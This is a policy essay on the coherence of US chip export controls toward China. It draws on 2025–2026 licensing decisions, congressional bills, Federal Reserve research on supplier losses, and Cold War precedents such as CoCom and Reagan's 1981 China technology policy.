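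The best-documented case is ASML, the Dutch company that dominates lithography. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes how Chinese companies on US lists bought more ASML machines for years before the Dutch government restricted the machines. Dutch sales of advanced lithography equipment to China doubled from 2022 to 2023 and doubled again the following year, according to *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026). Some of that rise would have happened anyway, because China was building new factories.

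This is good evidence that Chinese buyers stockpiled, but poor evidence that unsettled aims allowed them to. Biden's officials wanted to keep advanced machines out of China throughout those two years. Chinese buyers had time to stock up because Washington took a long time to persuade the Dutch government to cooperate.

The H200 is a better test because Washington did reverse itself on that chip, which gave Chinese companies a chance to stockpile. They reportedly ordered more than two million H200s for 2026, which by McGuire's figures is more computing power than China could have added that year without them. They received far fewer, mainly because Beijing held up the imports, and Washington can't count on Beijing to do that every time.

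### Renting what one cannot buy

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that they could not buy at home. Esposito and Sergi mention a Shanghai start-up that used Nvidia's Blackwell systems through an arrangement in Indonesia. So for most of 2026, BIS attached strict conditions to H200s going to China while a Chinese company could legally use much better chips abroad.

Most observers agree that these measures undercut each other. When BIS closed the gap, John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, said that China had been exploiting such loopholes "for years" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

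Unsettled aims may have prolonged the gap, but they did not create it. The gap opened with the first chip rule in October 2022, under a Biden administration that wanted the largest possible lead, and lasted just over four years, continuing under an administration that wanted to sell chips. It arose partly because export control law deals mainly with goods, software and technology that move, and a rented chip stays where it is.

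Foundation for American Innovation's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime* (2026), a letter conservative groups sent to House leaders that August, gives a stronger example of measures in conflict. The groups complained that legal chip sales to China worsen shortages for American and allied buyers. They also cited reports that a Chinese developer had trained its Kimi K3 model partly on smuggled or otherwise restricted Blackwell chips inside China. If those reports are right, the government was licensing one supply of chips to China while failing to stop another. Officials who had settled on keeping the largest possible lead over China would not have licensed the legal sales. If they had settled on market share instead, they would have worried more about the smuggling, since a smuggled Blackwell competes with a licensed H200.

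### Too few people to check the machines

BIS has limited staff, and every H200 application gives them more to check. CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis in Washington, calls the new licensing system "administratively dense". Officials who spend their time on chips may have less time for chipmaking equipment.

If that is happening, it is probably a bad use of their time. Toner's case for equipment controls rests on the small number of suppliers, but equipment is also easier to control in practice. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* points out that factories order the machines in small lots, and that the machines are heavy and hard to transport, install and maintain. Chips are small, and manufacturers make them by the million. Time spent on lithography licences should therefore prevent more than the same time spent on chip shipments.

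There is solid evidence that BIS is short of resources. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, write that its small budget and outdated technology make it hard to enforce the existing rules, and that the $450 million the administration requested for the 2027 fiscal year would not close the gap. They also show that a single check can involve a lot of work, since an inspector who only counts boxes can miss servers that have been swapped for replicas. In a 2026 indictment, prosecutors alleged that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro had shipped servers to China and replaced them with non-working replicas bearing copied serial-number stickers. One of the accused allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant when inspectors came.

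American officials need Chinese approval to inspect equipment at a factory in China. Approval can take weeks, and by then the equipment may have been moved.

None of this proves that chip licences have taken staff time away from equipment licences. BIS does not publish how its staff divide their time, and the best-known lapses on equipment and memory, such as the one over the toolmaker AMEC, came before BIS was processing H200 applications. This charge is the weakest of the five, but Congress could easily test it by asking BIS how many officers handle each kind of licence and how long they spend on it.

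### Allies and their sales

An ally that joins the controls loses sales immediately but gains security only if Washington keeps the policy going long enough to matter. If the Dutch government thought the policy had a 90 per cent chance of lasting, the security benefit would have to be worth about 1.1 times the lost sales to justify joining. At 50 per cent, the benefit would have to be worth twice the lost sales. These probabilities are invented, but they show why an ally might refuse to join even if it agrees with Washington about China.

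Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the unsettled aim is a problem for the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan, whose companies plan around American rules and have found them "inconsistent and mercurial". Eoyang, the former Pentagon official, told the US-China Business Council that the Biden administration asked Japan for export controls while deepening defence cooperation with it, and that countries find it hard to do "tough things at the behest of their friends" when they doubt the friendship.

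Washington has also set an awkward example for its allies. In early 2026, according to CEPA, the administration licensed TSMC to keep shipping American chipmaking tools to its factories in China. It had sensible reasons, since many manufacturers depend on the ordinary chips those factories make. But a Dutch or Japanese official could still ask why ASML or Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest equipment maker, should give up similar business.

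The two companies' actions are better evidence than outsiders' accounts of them. Both still service machines they have installed in Chinese factories, which keeps those machines running and allows small upgrades. They can also still legally sell many of their older tools to most Chinese chipmakers, although the Dutch government has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019.

The claim that US inconsistency makes allies less willing to cooperate is plausible, but so far it rests mostly on expert opinion. Neither Chatham House nor Eoyang names a control that the Netherlands or Japan refused or abandoned because of the reversals in 2025. Both governments were also slow to restrict sales under Biden, when the aim was clear and US officials were courting them. Lost revenue explains much of the same reluctance.

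### What a listing costs American suppliers

The most careful quantitative work in this debate is by Crosignani and colleagues at the Federal Reserve and the University of Massachusetts. They identified 732 Chinese companies, universities and institutes that BIS had placed on the Entity List or two related lists, then used a database of business relationships to find their American suppliers.

They first looked at share prices. Their sample contains 250 cases between 2010 and 2022 in which BIS listed a Chinese customer of one of 156 American suppliers. For each case, they predicted the supplier's return from how its shares had followed the wider market between 150 and 50 days before the listing. The actual return minus this prediction is the *abnormal return*, which should reflect news about the company itself.

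Suppliers' share prices showed no significant abnormal movement in the ten days before a listing. Over the following 20 days they fell 2.5 per cent further than predicted, which cost the average supplier $857 million in market value. Multiplying that average by the 156 suppliers gives a total loss of about $130 billion.

They then compared the suppliers with other exporters to China in the same industry and size group, from three years before a listing to three years after.

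| Outcome for affected American suppliers | Change after a customer's listing |
|---|---|
| Relationships ended with Chinese customers that BIS had not listed | 50 to 75 per cent more |
| New relationships with Chinese customers | 60 to 68 per cent fewer |
| American customers | No significant change |
| Revenue | Down 8.6 per cent |
| Employees | Down 6.6 per cent |
| Capital spending | No significant change |

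The suppliers did not make up for the lost customers with new ones in allied countries either. The listed Chinese companies adjusted much better. They replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones, so their total number of suppliers hardly changed.

ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) uses an economic model to argue that chip controls also reduce what American companies can spend on research. The Federal Reserve study found that capital spending held up, but capital spending is mostly on buildings and equipment, so the finding doesn't settle whether the controls reduce research spending.

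The study's $130 billion figure measures what controls cost, whether or not the policy behind them is coherent, though people sometimes cite it as the price of incoherent policy. Every case in the study is a restriction, and its share-price sample ends in 2022, before the reversals of 2025. It does not compare companies facing a steady policy with companies facing an erratic one.

The most relevant finding is that suppliers dropped Chinese customers that BIS had not listed. The researchers suggest that suppliers may have feared that BIS would list those customers next, or that the customers would pass goods on to a listed company and leave the supplier liable. Only the first explanation involves uncertainty about future listings, and suppliers would have the same fear if the government had a clear plan to keep adding names.

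CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*, a reply to one of the researchers, accepts that controls reduce American companies' sales but says that those companies' position relative to foreign rivals matters more. On that view, good controls also block supplies from other countries, so that nobody else takes the business. That standard is reasonable, but the controls in the study did badly by it, because non-American suppliers of the listed Chinese firms earned more revenue after the listings.

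Researchers could measure incoherence by studying decisions that the government later reversed. If BIS restricts a chip and then releases it three months later, an exporter's market value should fall and then recover. Any loss that remains, after accounting for other news, would be a rough estimate of what unpredictability cost. Nobody seems to have made this estimate for the H20.

There is still good reason to think that companies have found it hard to plan, and this problem is more clearly linked to unsettled aims than any of the other charges. The unenforced Diffusion Rule stayed on the books for 18 months. In February 2026 the administration circulated a draft rule on worldwide chip sales, then withdrew it from review within weeks. A former official told reporters that the withdrawal probably reflected unresolved divisions over how to achieve dominance in AI, according to Esposito and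 Sergi. During those 18 months, a company deciding whether to build a data centre in Malaysia had only an unenforced rule to plan around, with no replacement.

### Congress writes its own priorities

Members of Congress have responded by trying to set some of the priorities in law. They began with the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to offer their products to American customers before exporting them. The Senate passed it in 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, but the final version left it out. Nvidia had led a lobbying campaign against it with White House support, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

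Supporters of controls did much better in 2026. On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the new defence bill, the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which includes three chip bills. The House had not voted as of 9 December, but Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, reported that it could do so that week. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, as Faisal notes, so the measures have a good chance of becoming law.

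| Bill | What it would put first | Earlier vote | Position on 9 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | American buyers over foreign ones | Senate passed it within the 2025 defence bill | Dropped in 2025 and not among the three chip bills added in 2026 |
| AI Overwatch Act | Withholding the newest chips over selling them | House committee, 42–2 | In the defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Preventing smuggling | House committee, 42–0 | In the defence bill |
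| MATCH Act | Equipment controls over American and allied sales | House committee, 36–8 | In the defence bill, in a softer form |
| Remote Access Security Act | Limiting computing power wherever the chips are | Full House, 369–22 | Not law; the defence bill would require BIS to license remote access |

The AI Overwatch Act comes closest to ranking the aims. Its ban on Blackwell sales would hold for at least 18 months, regardless of what Nvidia would earn or what Beijing offered in return. If the bill became law in December 2026, Trump could not trade access to those chips before about June 2028. The version that the House committee approved would also give both chambers 30 days to review other licences for advanced chips, much as they review arms sales. That power may be weaker than it sounds, because a President can veto an objection to an arms sale.

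The ban would not set the size of the American lead. At the recent pace of improvement, the best chips will be about twice as powerful after 18 months. Congress could then extend the ban, or it could release Blackwell and still leave China further behind the frontier than if China could buy Blackwell today. The bill also leaves H200 sales under case-by-case review, so an official could not use it to decide on the hypothetical order for 100,000 of them.

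The Chip Security Act concerns enforcement. The version that the House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a way of checking whether exported chips had been diverted. One method measures how long a chip takes to respond to a signal from a server in a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that responds within ten milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. The department could choose inspections instead. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls only for "periodic" inspections, which would give smugglers time to prepare, rather than random ones. The Super Micro case suggests that this weakness is serious.

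The MATCH Act began as a ban on selling advanced chipmaking equipment anywhere in China, and it would have applied American rules to foreign machines if allies did not adopt similar ones. McGuire told Reuters that the softened text would still stop companies from using American technology in several important tools that they may now export to China. The Act would settle more clearly than any strategy document has whether controls should focus on equipment or chips. It might also confirm the allies' fears about Washington, since Congress would be compelling them instead of persuading them.

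These bills don't fully supply the missing strategy, although their supporters had a coherent argument well before the Nvidia scandal. The committee votes took place between January and April 2026, and the August letter supporting the AI Overwatch Act, which Sacks had opposed, quoted the administration's own AI Action Plan on denying computing power to adversaries. But the scandal helped get the bills into the final text. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reported in November that lawmakers and advocates thought the news had improved the bills' chances, and momentum grew again after Huang, whom Nvidia has since rehired, testified in early December. The bills also don't specify how Congress would determine whether the controls had worked.

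### The case for leaving the aim open

A government that has not committed to a single aim for its export controls can use them to bargain. An official required to put the American lead above every other aim might have had to refuse the 2025 deals that restarted rare earth shipments. This flexibility may now be more useful to the White House because the Supreme Court has limited the President's power to impose some tariffs, and CEPA expects export controls to become a more important source of leverage as a result.

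The drawback of an unsettled aim is that everyone knows the controls may be traded away. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported that when Xi visited Washington in September 2026, Senate Democrats held a news conference to press Trump over his dealings with Xi. Beijing has an incentive to hold back concessions until it learns which control it can get removed. It had already denounced the chip bills in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

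Technology also changes faster than law. Chatham House argues that developers now get much of their progress from more efficient methods, which lets Chinese companies work around a shortage of chips, and that people will eventually circumvent any single point of control. If so, a law built around one generation of Nvidia products could soon control the wrong thing. The 18-month limit on the Blackwell ban partly addresses this problem because it forces Congress to reconsider the ban. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, opposed adding chip rules to the defence bill because they could harm the American chip industry.

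Several of these problems also arise when the aim is clear. In 2024, while Biden's officials were still pursuing the largest possible lead, three people reportedly used a company called "Luxuriate Your Life" to buy $390 million of servers that contained banned Nvidia chips and then went to Malaysia. Restricted goods also got through Cold War controls. *CTRL+EXP+DEL* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that companies affected by the 2014 US restrictions on exports to Russia, which had a clear purpose, also exported less of other products and to other countries, and that their average payroll fell.

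These are good reasons not to blame every failure on the lack of a strategy, but they do less to justify having none. A government can keep Beijing uncertain about its plans and still give its own licensing officers a list of the controls it would trade away and what it would want in return. If the reports of Lutnick and Bessent's quarrel over Megaspeed are accurate, Trump's cabinet had no such list even in private.

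## Whether an agreed strategy would make controls steadier

During the Cold War, almost everyone in Washington, including presidents of both parties, saw the Soviet Union as the main danger to the United States, and America's closest allies mostly did too. If such agreement were enough to keep export controls steady, Cold War controls should have been steady.

### CoCom and its three problems

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, known as CoCom. Its members, eventually 17, included most of NATO and Japan. They met in Paris to agree on lists of technologies to keep from the Soviet bloc, such as computers, telecommunications systems and metalworking machinery. A member could ask for an exception if it could show that an item no longer mattered militarily or was unlikely to reach military users. CoCom was never based on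 a treaty, because some governments wanted to play down their discrimination against Soviet trade. The members disbanded it in 1994.

Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, draw three lessons from CoCom: control lists grow, technology leaks, and allies quarrel.

CoCom's members meant to restrict only militarily important goods, but American officials kept finding reasons to add more. In 1976 a Pentagon panel concluded that the knowledge needed to design and make a product mattered more than the product itself. The Pentagon then drew up a list of critical technologies in 15 broad areas, including software and sensors. Such knowledge is useful to both civilians and soldiers, so it was harder to decide what to leave off the list. *From Cold War Sanctions to Weaponized Interdependence* (Kline and Hwang, 2021) notes that the panel had actually recommended shorter CoCom lists.

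Crises added to the pressure for stricter controls. When the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, some of its troops arrived in trucks from a factory that Western companies had helped to equip. Members of Congress were outraged, and officials learned that it was safer to restrict too much than too little. In the 1980s the Pentagon insisted on controlling exports of personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop.

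Washington also used the controls for purposes other than limiting Soviet military power. Presidents Carter and Reagan restricted exports in response to the trial of a dissident, the invasion of Afghanistan and the crisis in Poland. At other times, State Department officials wanted to loosen controls to encourage Moscow to sign arms control agreements. Companies called this "light switch" diplomacy. Everyone agreed on the threat but disagreed about whether the controls were meant to weaken the Soviet military or to influence Soviet behaviour. Lind and Mastanduno see the same problem in the 2025 decision to release the H20 and chip design software while bargaining over minerals.

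Technology leaked to the Soviet Union just as persistently. By the early 1980s about a thousand KGB agents were trying to steal foreign technology, around 60 of them from the Soviet consulate near Silicon Valley. The Pentagon estimated that Soviet efforts to acquire technology cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 in the mid-1980s. Legal sales also contributed. During the détente of the 1970s, CoCom members requested thousands of exceptions a year. The Nixon administration let an American company sell precision machines for making ball bearings, which probably helped the Soviets improve their missile guidance.

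The best-known violation shows how one leak can cause another. The Japanese company Toshiba refused to sell the Soviet Union advanced milling machines until it learned that French companies were already selling similar equipment. Toshiba and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, then supplied machines that Soviet shipyards used to make quieter submarine propellers.

The worst dispute among the allies followed the declaration of martial law in Poland in 1981. European governments were helping to build a gas pipeline from the Soviet Union, and the Reagan administration extended its sanctions to European companies that used American technology. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister and usually one of Reagan's closest friends, said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." European governments told their companies to ignore the American rules and honour their contracts.

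Lind and Mastanduno expect all three problems to be worse with China. Trade with the Soviet bloc made up at most 10 per cent of CoCom members' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Chinese companies are also much better than Soviet ones were at learning from foreign technology and improving on it.

CoCom may still have worked. A leading study of Soviet technology imports concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power, although Lind and Mastanduno think central planning held the Soviet Union back more. But the record is hard to reconcile with the idea that a common enemy keeps controls steady.

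CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its members had agreed to embargo only a narrow set of militarily significant goods. The Soviet threat was about as obvious then as in the 1980s, since the decade included the Cuban missile crisis. Agreement on how far the controls should extend may therefore have helped more than agreement about who the enemy was. But the two periods also differed in other ways. Washington deferred more to its allies in the 1960s, and the arms race depended less on electronics.

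### A strategy that opened exports to China

The clearest case of a strategy changing American technology exports is one that led the United States to sell more to China. During the Korean War, Washington had led its allies in creating a separate committee, ChinCom, with stricter limits for China than for the Soviet Union. *Chinese Military Modernization* describes how Britain organised the opposition to this "China differential". According to the Jamestown Foundation (2023), the allies merged ChinCom into CoCom in 1957.

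By the 1970s China and the Soviet Union were enemies, and Washington saw an opportunity. In January 1980 the Carter administration began extensive defence cooperation with China and offered to sell it non-lethal military equipment, according to the Congressional Research Service (1981). Some American analysts wanted to sell China weapons as well.

Reagan discussed controls on technology sales to China at a National Security Council meeting on 4 June 1981. According to the minutes in the Reagan Library's *NSC 00012 June 4, 1981 (2)* (1981), Secretary of State Alexander Haig said that China tied down 52 Soviet divisions, a quarter of Soviet forces. Reagan approved looser controls to strengthen China as a "strategic counterweight" to the Soviet Union. China could now buy technology at roughly twice the level that the United States had sold to the Soviets before they invaded Afghanistan.

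This decision met three of the four tests of a strategy quite well. It identified a threat and a goal, and it ranked the danger from Moscow above the risk of helping China, but it had no measure of success.

However, officials also had other reasons for supporting it. Two days before the meeting, James Lilley of the National Security Council staff recommended an even looser policy in a memo (Reagan Library, *NSC 00012 June 4, 1981 (1)*, 1981). He wrote that it would "soften up the Chinese" before American moves on Taiwan and that America would make more money. He dropped the recommendation on the day of the meeting because the secretaries of state, defence and commerce had all backed the more cautious option. This was the kind of bargaining Allison described, but the participants shared an aim and were bargaining over how far to pursue it.

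Getting the licensing system to follow the new strategy was much harder than adopting it. Haig complained that the Carter administration had made promises to China that its own officials would not carry out. Licence applications had been pending for 18 months for computers for a United Nations-backed census, and for more than two years for a medical scanner for a Beijing hospital. Malcolm Baldrige, the commerce secretary, said lower-level Pentagon staff had "dug in their heels". Admiral Bobby Inman of the CIA thought they were slow because they expected the Soviets to ask for whatever China got. He said the resistance would disappear if the President clearly distinguished between the two countries.

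An agreed strategy did not make controls steadier in the early 1980s. In September 1981 Reagan signed a directive, the White House's *Munitions/Technology Transfer to the People's Republic of China* (1981), that told officials to "minimize" the risk in four areas: nuclear weapons, anti-submarine warfare, electronic warfare and intelligence gathering. Almost any useful technology carries some risk, so a cautious official could read this as a reason to refuse an export. Two years later, in their *Assessment of the Risks and Benefits in Technology Transfer to China* (1983), the Joint Chiefs of Staff said that similar wording in the June decision had caused confusion. They suggested keeping the risk "at a manageable level" instead, and wanted to drop the rule about twice the Soviet level.

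In November 1983, 29 months after the meeting, the administration moved China into the same export category as friendly countries. *Technology Transfer Policy Towards the People's Republic of China* (1983), a memo written that month by the Commerce Department's under secretary for international trade, warned that the new policy was "in danger of foundering" in CoCom. American officials planned to clear the simplest applications within ten days, but CoCom could take 60 to 90 days or longer to approve them. The under secretary expected the number of China cases going to CoCom to rise from 890 in 1983 to 4,000 in 1984. A puzzled French official had asked him what the United States was up to, and had worried about what China might become in five to fifteen years.

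The Joint Chiefs supported the policy but had the same worry, warning that the combined effect of many technologies could make China a serious threat in the twenty-first century. Nobody set a date for reconsidering the policy. The main reason for strengthening China disappeared when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. By then the United States had imposed an arms embargo on China over the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, but from early 1994 it greatly loosened its controls on technology in general. A House Select Committee found that licensing activity fell by more than 55 per cent from its 1993 level.

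An agreed strategy can redirect export controls without making them steadier. The Soviet Union remained Washington's main rival from 1950 to 1990, but over those years American export controls on China went from stricter than those on the Soviet Union to considerably looser.

### Who paid for the research

*Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them* (Bloomfield and Gordon, 2026) gives a different explanation for the Cold War record. It argues that the controls were stable largely because technology companies depended on the federal government, which could block their sales to the East and more than make up for the lost revenue.

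In 1960 the federal government funded 65 per cent of American research and development, and businesses funded 33 per cent. American defence-related spending made up more than a third of research funding worldwide. NASA and the Defense Department were the only buyers of semiconductors for the first four years of production. By 2024 businesses were funding 75 per cent of American research and development, and the federal government 19 per cent. Federal purchases now account for less than 1 per cent of sales at Micron, Alphabet, Microsoft, Qualcomm and Meta.

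US chip companies came to rely on China. In 2022 Chinese orders made up more than 20 per cent of sales at Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm. In 2025 almost half of Qualcomm's sales were to companies headquartered in China. The chief executives of Nvidia, Micron, Apple and Tesla went with Trump to Beijing in May 2026. Bloomfield and Gordon conclude that controls now work like a tax on the companies the United States needs for its technological lead, and that the government keeps easing the controls when those companies complain.

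Bloomfield and Gordon propose pairing stricter controls with tax credits for the industries that lose sales. The credits would protect research spending and reduce the pressure to loosen the controls. Some people say that losing sales to China would not hurt innovation because Nvidia can sell every chip it can make. Bloomfield and Gordon reply that this may be true in the short run, but that companies plan research around the size of their future market. Others object to giving public money to some of the richest companies in the world. Bloomfield and Gordon concede that this objection has some force, but say that the government can design credits that boost research rather than profits.

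That answer creates a problem for the other half of their proposal. Suppose controls cost a chip company $5 billion a year in profit, and it cuts research by $1 billion as a result. A $1 billion research credit would reverse the cut, but the company would still have lost the $5 billion and would still have a strong reason to lobby. To win its support, the government would also have to replace much of the lost profit, which is the handout that critics object to. These figures are invented, but the gap between lost profit and lost research spending would be large for any company as profitable as Nvidia.

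### Purpose or dependence

Washington's controls on the Soviet Union followed relations with Moscow much more closely than they followed research budgets, loosening in the 1970s and tightening after 1979. If federal money had kept the controls stable, they should have weakened as the government's share of research spending fell. *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China* (Levin, Hsu and Cho, 2023) reports that companies and the federal government each spent about $43 billion on research in 1983. Yet the controls were stricter that year than in the mid-1970s, and American companies mostly complied without a public fight.

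Bloomfield and Gordon also seem to overstate how stable the Cold War controls were, given the thousands of exceptions a year and the reversal on China. Their case is stronger if it is about who could change the rules. American companies rarely forced a change then, whereas Nvidia's chief executive helped bring about at least one in 2025.

Even then, federal money may matter less than sales to the rival. American companies had little to lose in the Soviet Union, because about 85 per cent of US-Soviet trade was in farm goods that needed no export licence. West Germany, France and Japan sold the Soviets more advanced technology than the United States did, and it was their governments that resisted American demands. As members of alliances against the Soviet Union, they broadly shared Washington's purpose, but they had more business to protect. Europe's distance from Washington and its hopes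 for détente also explain some of their resistance.

Most plausibly, shared purpose determined whether the controls tightened or loosened, while lost sales determined how strongly companies and allies resisted them. A strategy for chips would therefore face more resistance than the Cold War controls did, though tax credits might reduce some of it. Tax credits would not have secured the supply of rare earth magnets, a concern that helped lead the Trump administration to lift its restriction on chip design software.

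### The case against grand strategy

Some scholars doubt that governments should look for an overarching strategy. Academics call this a *grand strategy*, a plan that coordinates all of a country's means, military and economic, towards its most important ends. In *Is Grand Strategy an Illusion?* (2021), the Columbia political scientist Richard Betts argues that the idea has less substance than its popularity suggests, because real policy is too messy to fit it.

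David Edelstein and Ronald Krebs went further in a 2015 *Foreign Affairs* essay, which The National Interest's *Why Grand Strategy Still Matters in a World of Chaos* summarises and then attacks. They argued that the world is too unpredictable for master plans, that people misread it in predictable ways, and that a divided bureaucracy cannot act as one. They also thought that writing strategies does harm, because it encourages officials to exaggerate threats and take on too much. In a passage quoted in Duck of Minerva's *Does Grand Strategy Matter* (2015), they accepted that American policy had been fairly coherent since the Second World War, but credited this mainly to lasting conditions such as American power and the influence of companies that profit from world trade. The post argues that this gives too little weight to the ideas of the people who built the post-war order.

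The history of export controls supports much of the critics' argument. CoCom's lists grew when alarm about the Soviet Union rose. Pentagon and Commerce officials interpreted the same presidential decision differently. In 1981, almost nobody was planning for a world without the Soviet Union.

Defenders of grand strategy mostly concede that it is difficult. Hal Brands, a historian who wrote a monograph on it for the US Army's Strategic Studies Institute, sees it as a framework for relating everyday decisions to long-term goals and warns against expecting a detailed plan. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Strategic Planning for the Next President, Part One* (2016) rejects the claim that strategy is impossible in practice and treats the problem as one of better planning. In *Foreign Policy Needs a Road Map* (2020), Gavin and Steinberg answered a later essay that Krebs wrote with Daniel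 Drezner and Randall Schweller. They agreed that political polarisation and a more complicated world make strategy harder, but argued that a country needs a strategy in exactly these conditions.

Critics would instead make smaller decisions and adjust them as events unfold. That works best when a government can see the results of one decision before it makes the next. It suits chip sales poorly, because the military effect of a sale may take years to appear and officials cannot take the chips back. The Carter administration's experience also counts against leaving decisions to the departments, which held up a hospital scanner for two years because nobody had settled how China differed from the Soviet Union.

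Export controls may need something narrower than the grand strategy both camps are arguing about. An official can decide on an application to export H200s without a theory of America's place in the world. Edelstein and Krebs could oppose grand strategy and still, without contradiction, want a clear rule for that official to apply.

### What a licensing official could use

The memos written in 1983 by the officials who had to apply Reagan's China policy are better evidence than most theories of strategy, because they record what those officials needed. Paul Wolfowitz, who chaired the government's working group on China, set out the choices in the State Department's *Technology Transfer for China* (1983). In 1982 the government had approved more than 97 per cent of trade with China by value, but the items it refused were the ones China wanted most.

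One proposal was for Commerce to publish two limits for every controlled item and update them every year. Commerce could approve sales below a "green line" by itself. Officials would review sales above a "red line" with a presumption of denial, and anything in between case by case. Under one of the options, the President would also say clearly that the United States was accepting more risk with China to achieve broader security aims.

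That statement would have given officials a ranked goal, which is probably what they needed first. A ranking protects officials who follow it. Without one, an official could get into trouble for arming China by approving a sale, but not for losing a counterweight to Moscow by refusing one.

But officials need the ranking as a number or a list before they can apply it, and the choice of number matters a great deal. The working group considered replacing the limit of twice the old Soviet level with one of 75 per cent of the best technology readily available to the rest of the world. Similar rules applied to Nvidia's chips give very different results for the H200, which scores about 15,800 on total processing performance.

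| Type of limit | Modern equivalent | Highest score allowed | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice an older level | Twice the H20 | About 4,740 | Over the limit |
| 75 per cent of the best available | 75 per cent of a B200 | About 27,000 | Under the limit |

The first limit stays fixed as chips improve, while the second rises with each new generation, which keeps the gap in quality roughly constant. An administration that wanted the largest possible lead would choose something like the first, and one that wanted to keep Chinese customers would choose something like the second. Neither limit would cap the total number of chips.

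A measure of success would help the people who decide whether to keep the limits more than it would help officials reviewing a single license application. No licensing official can tell whether one sale of 100,000 chips has changed the balance of power.

A review date comes second to the ranked goal, and it is the easiest of the three to write into a rule. Kline and Hwang conclude from decades of research that officials must update export controls quickly as technology changes. Companies would also know when to expect changes, although Chinese buyers would know too and might stockpile before each date. Most importantly, someone would have to check whether the original reason still held. Reviews of the 1981 policy every five years would have included one in 1991, the year the Soviet Union collapsed.
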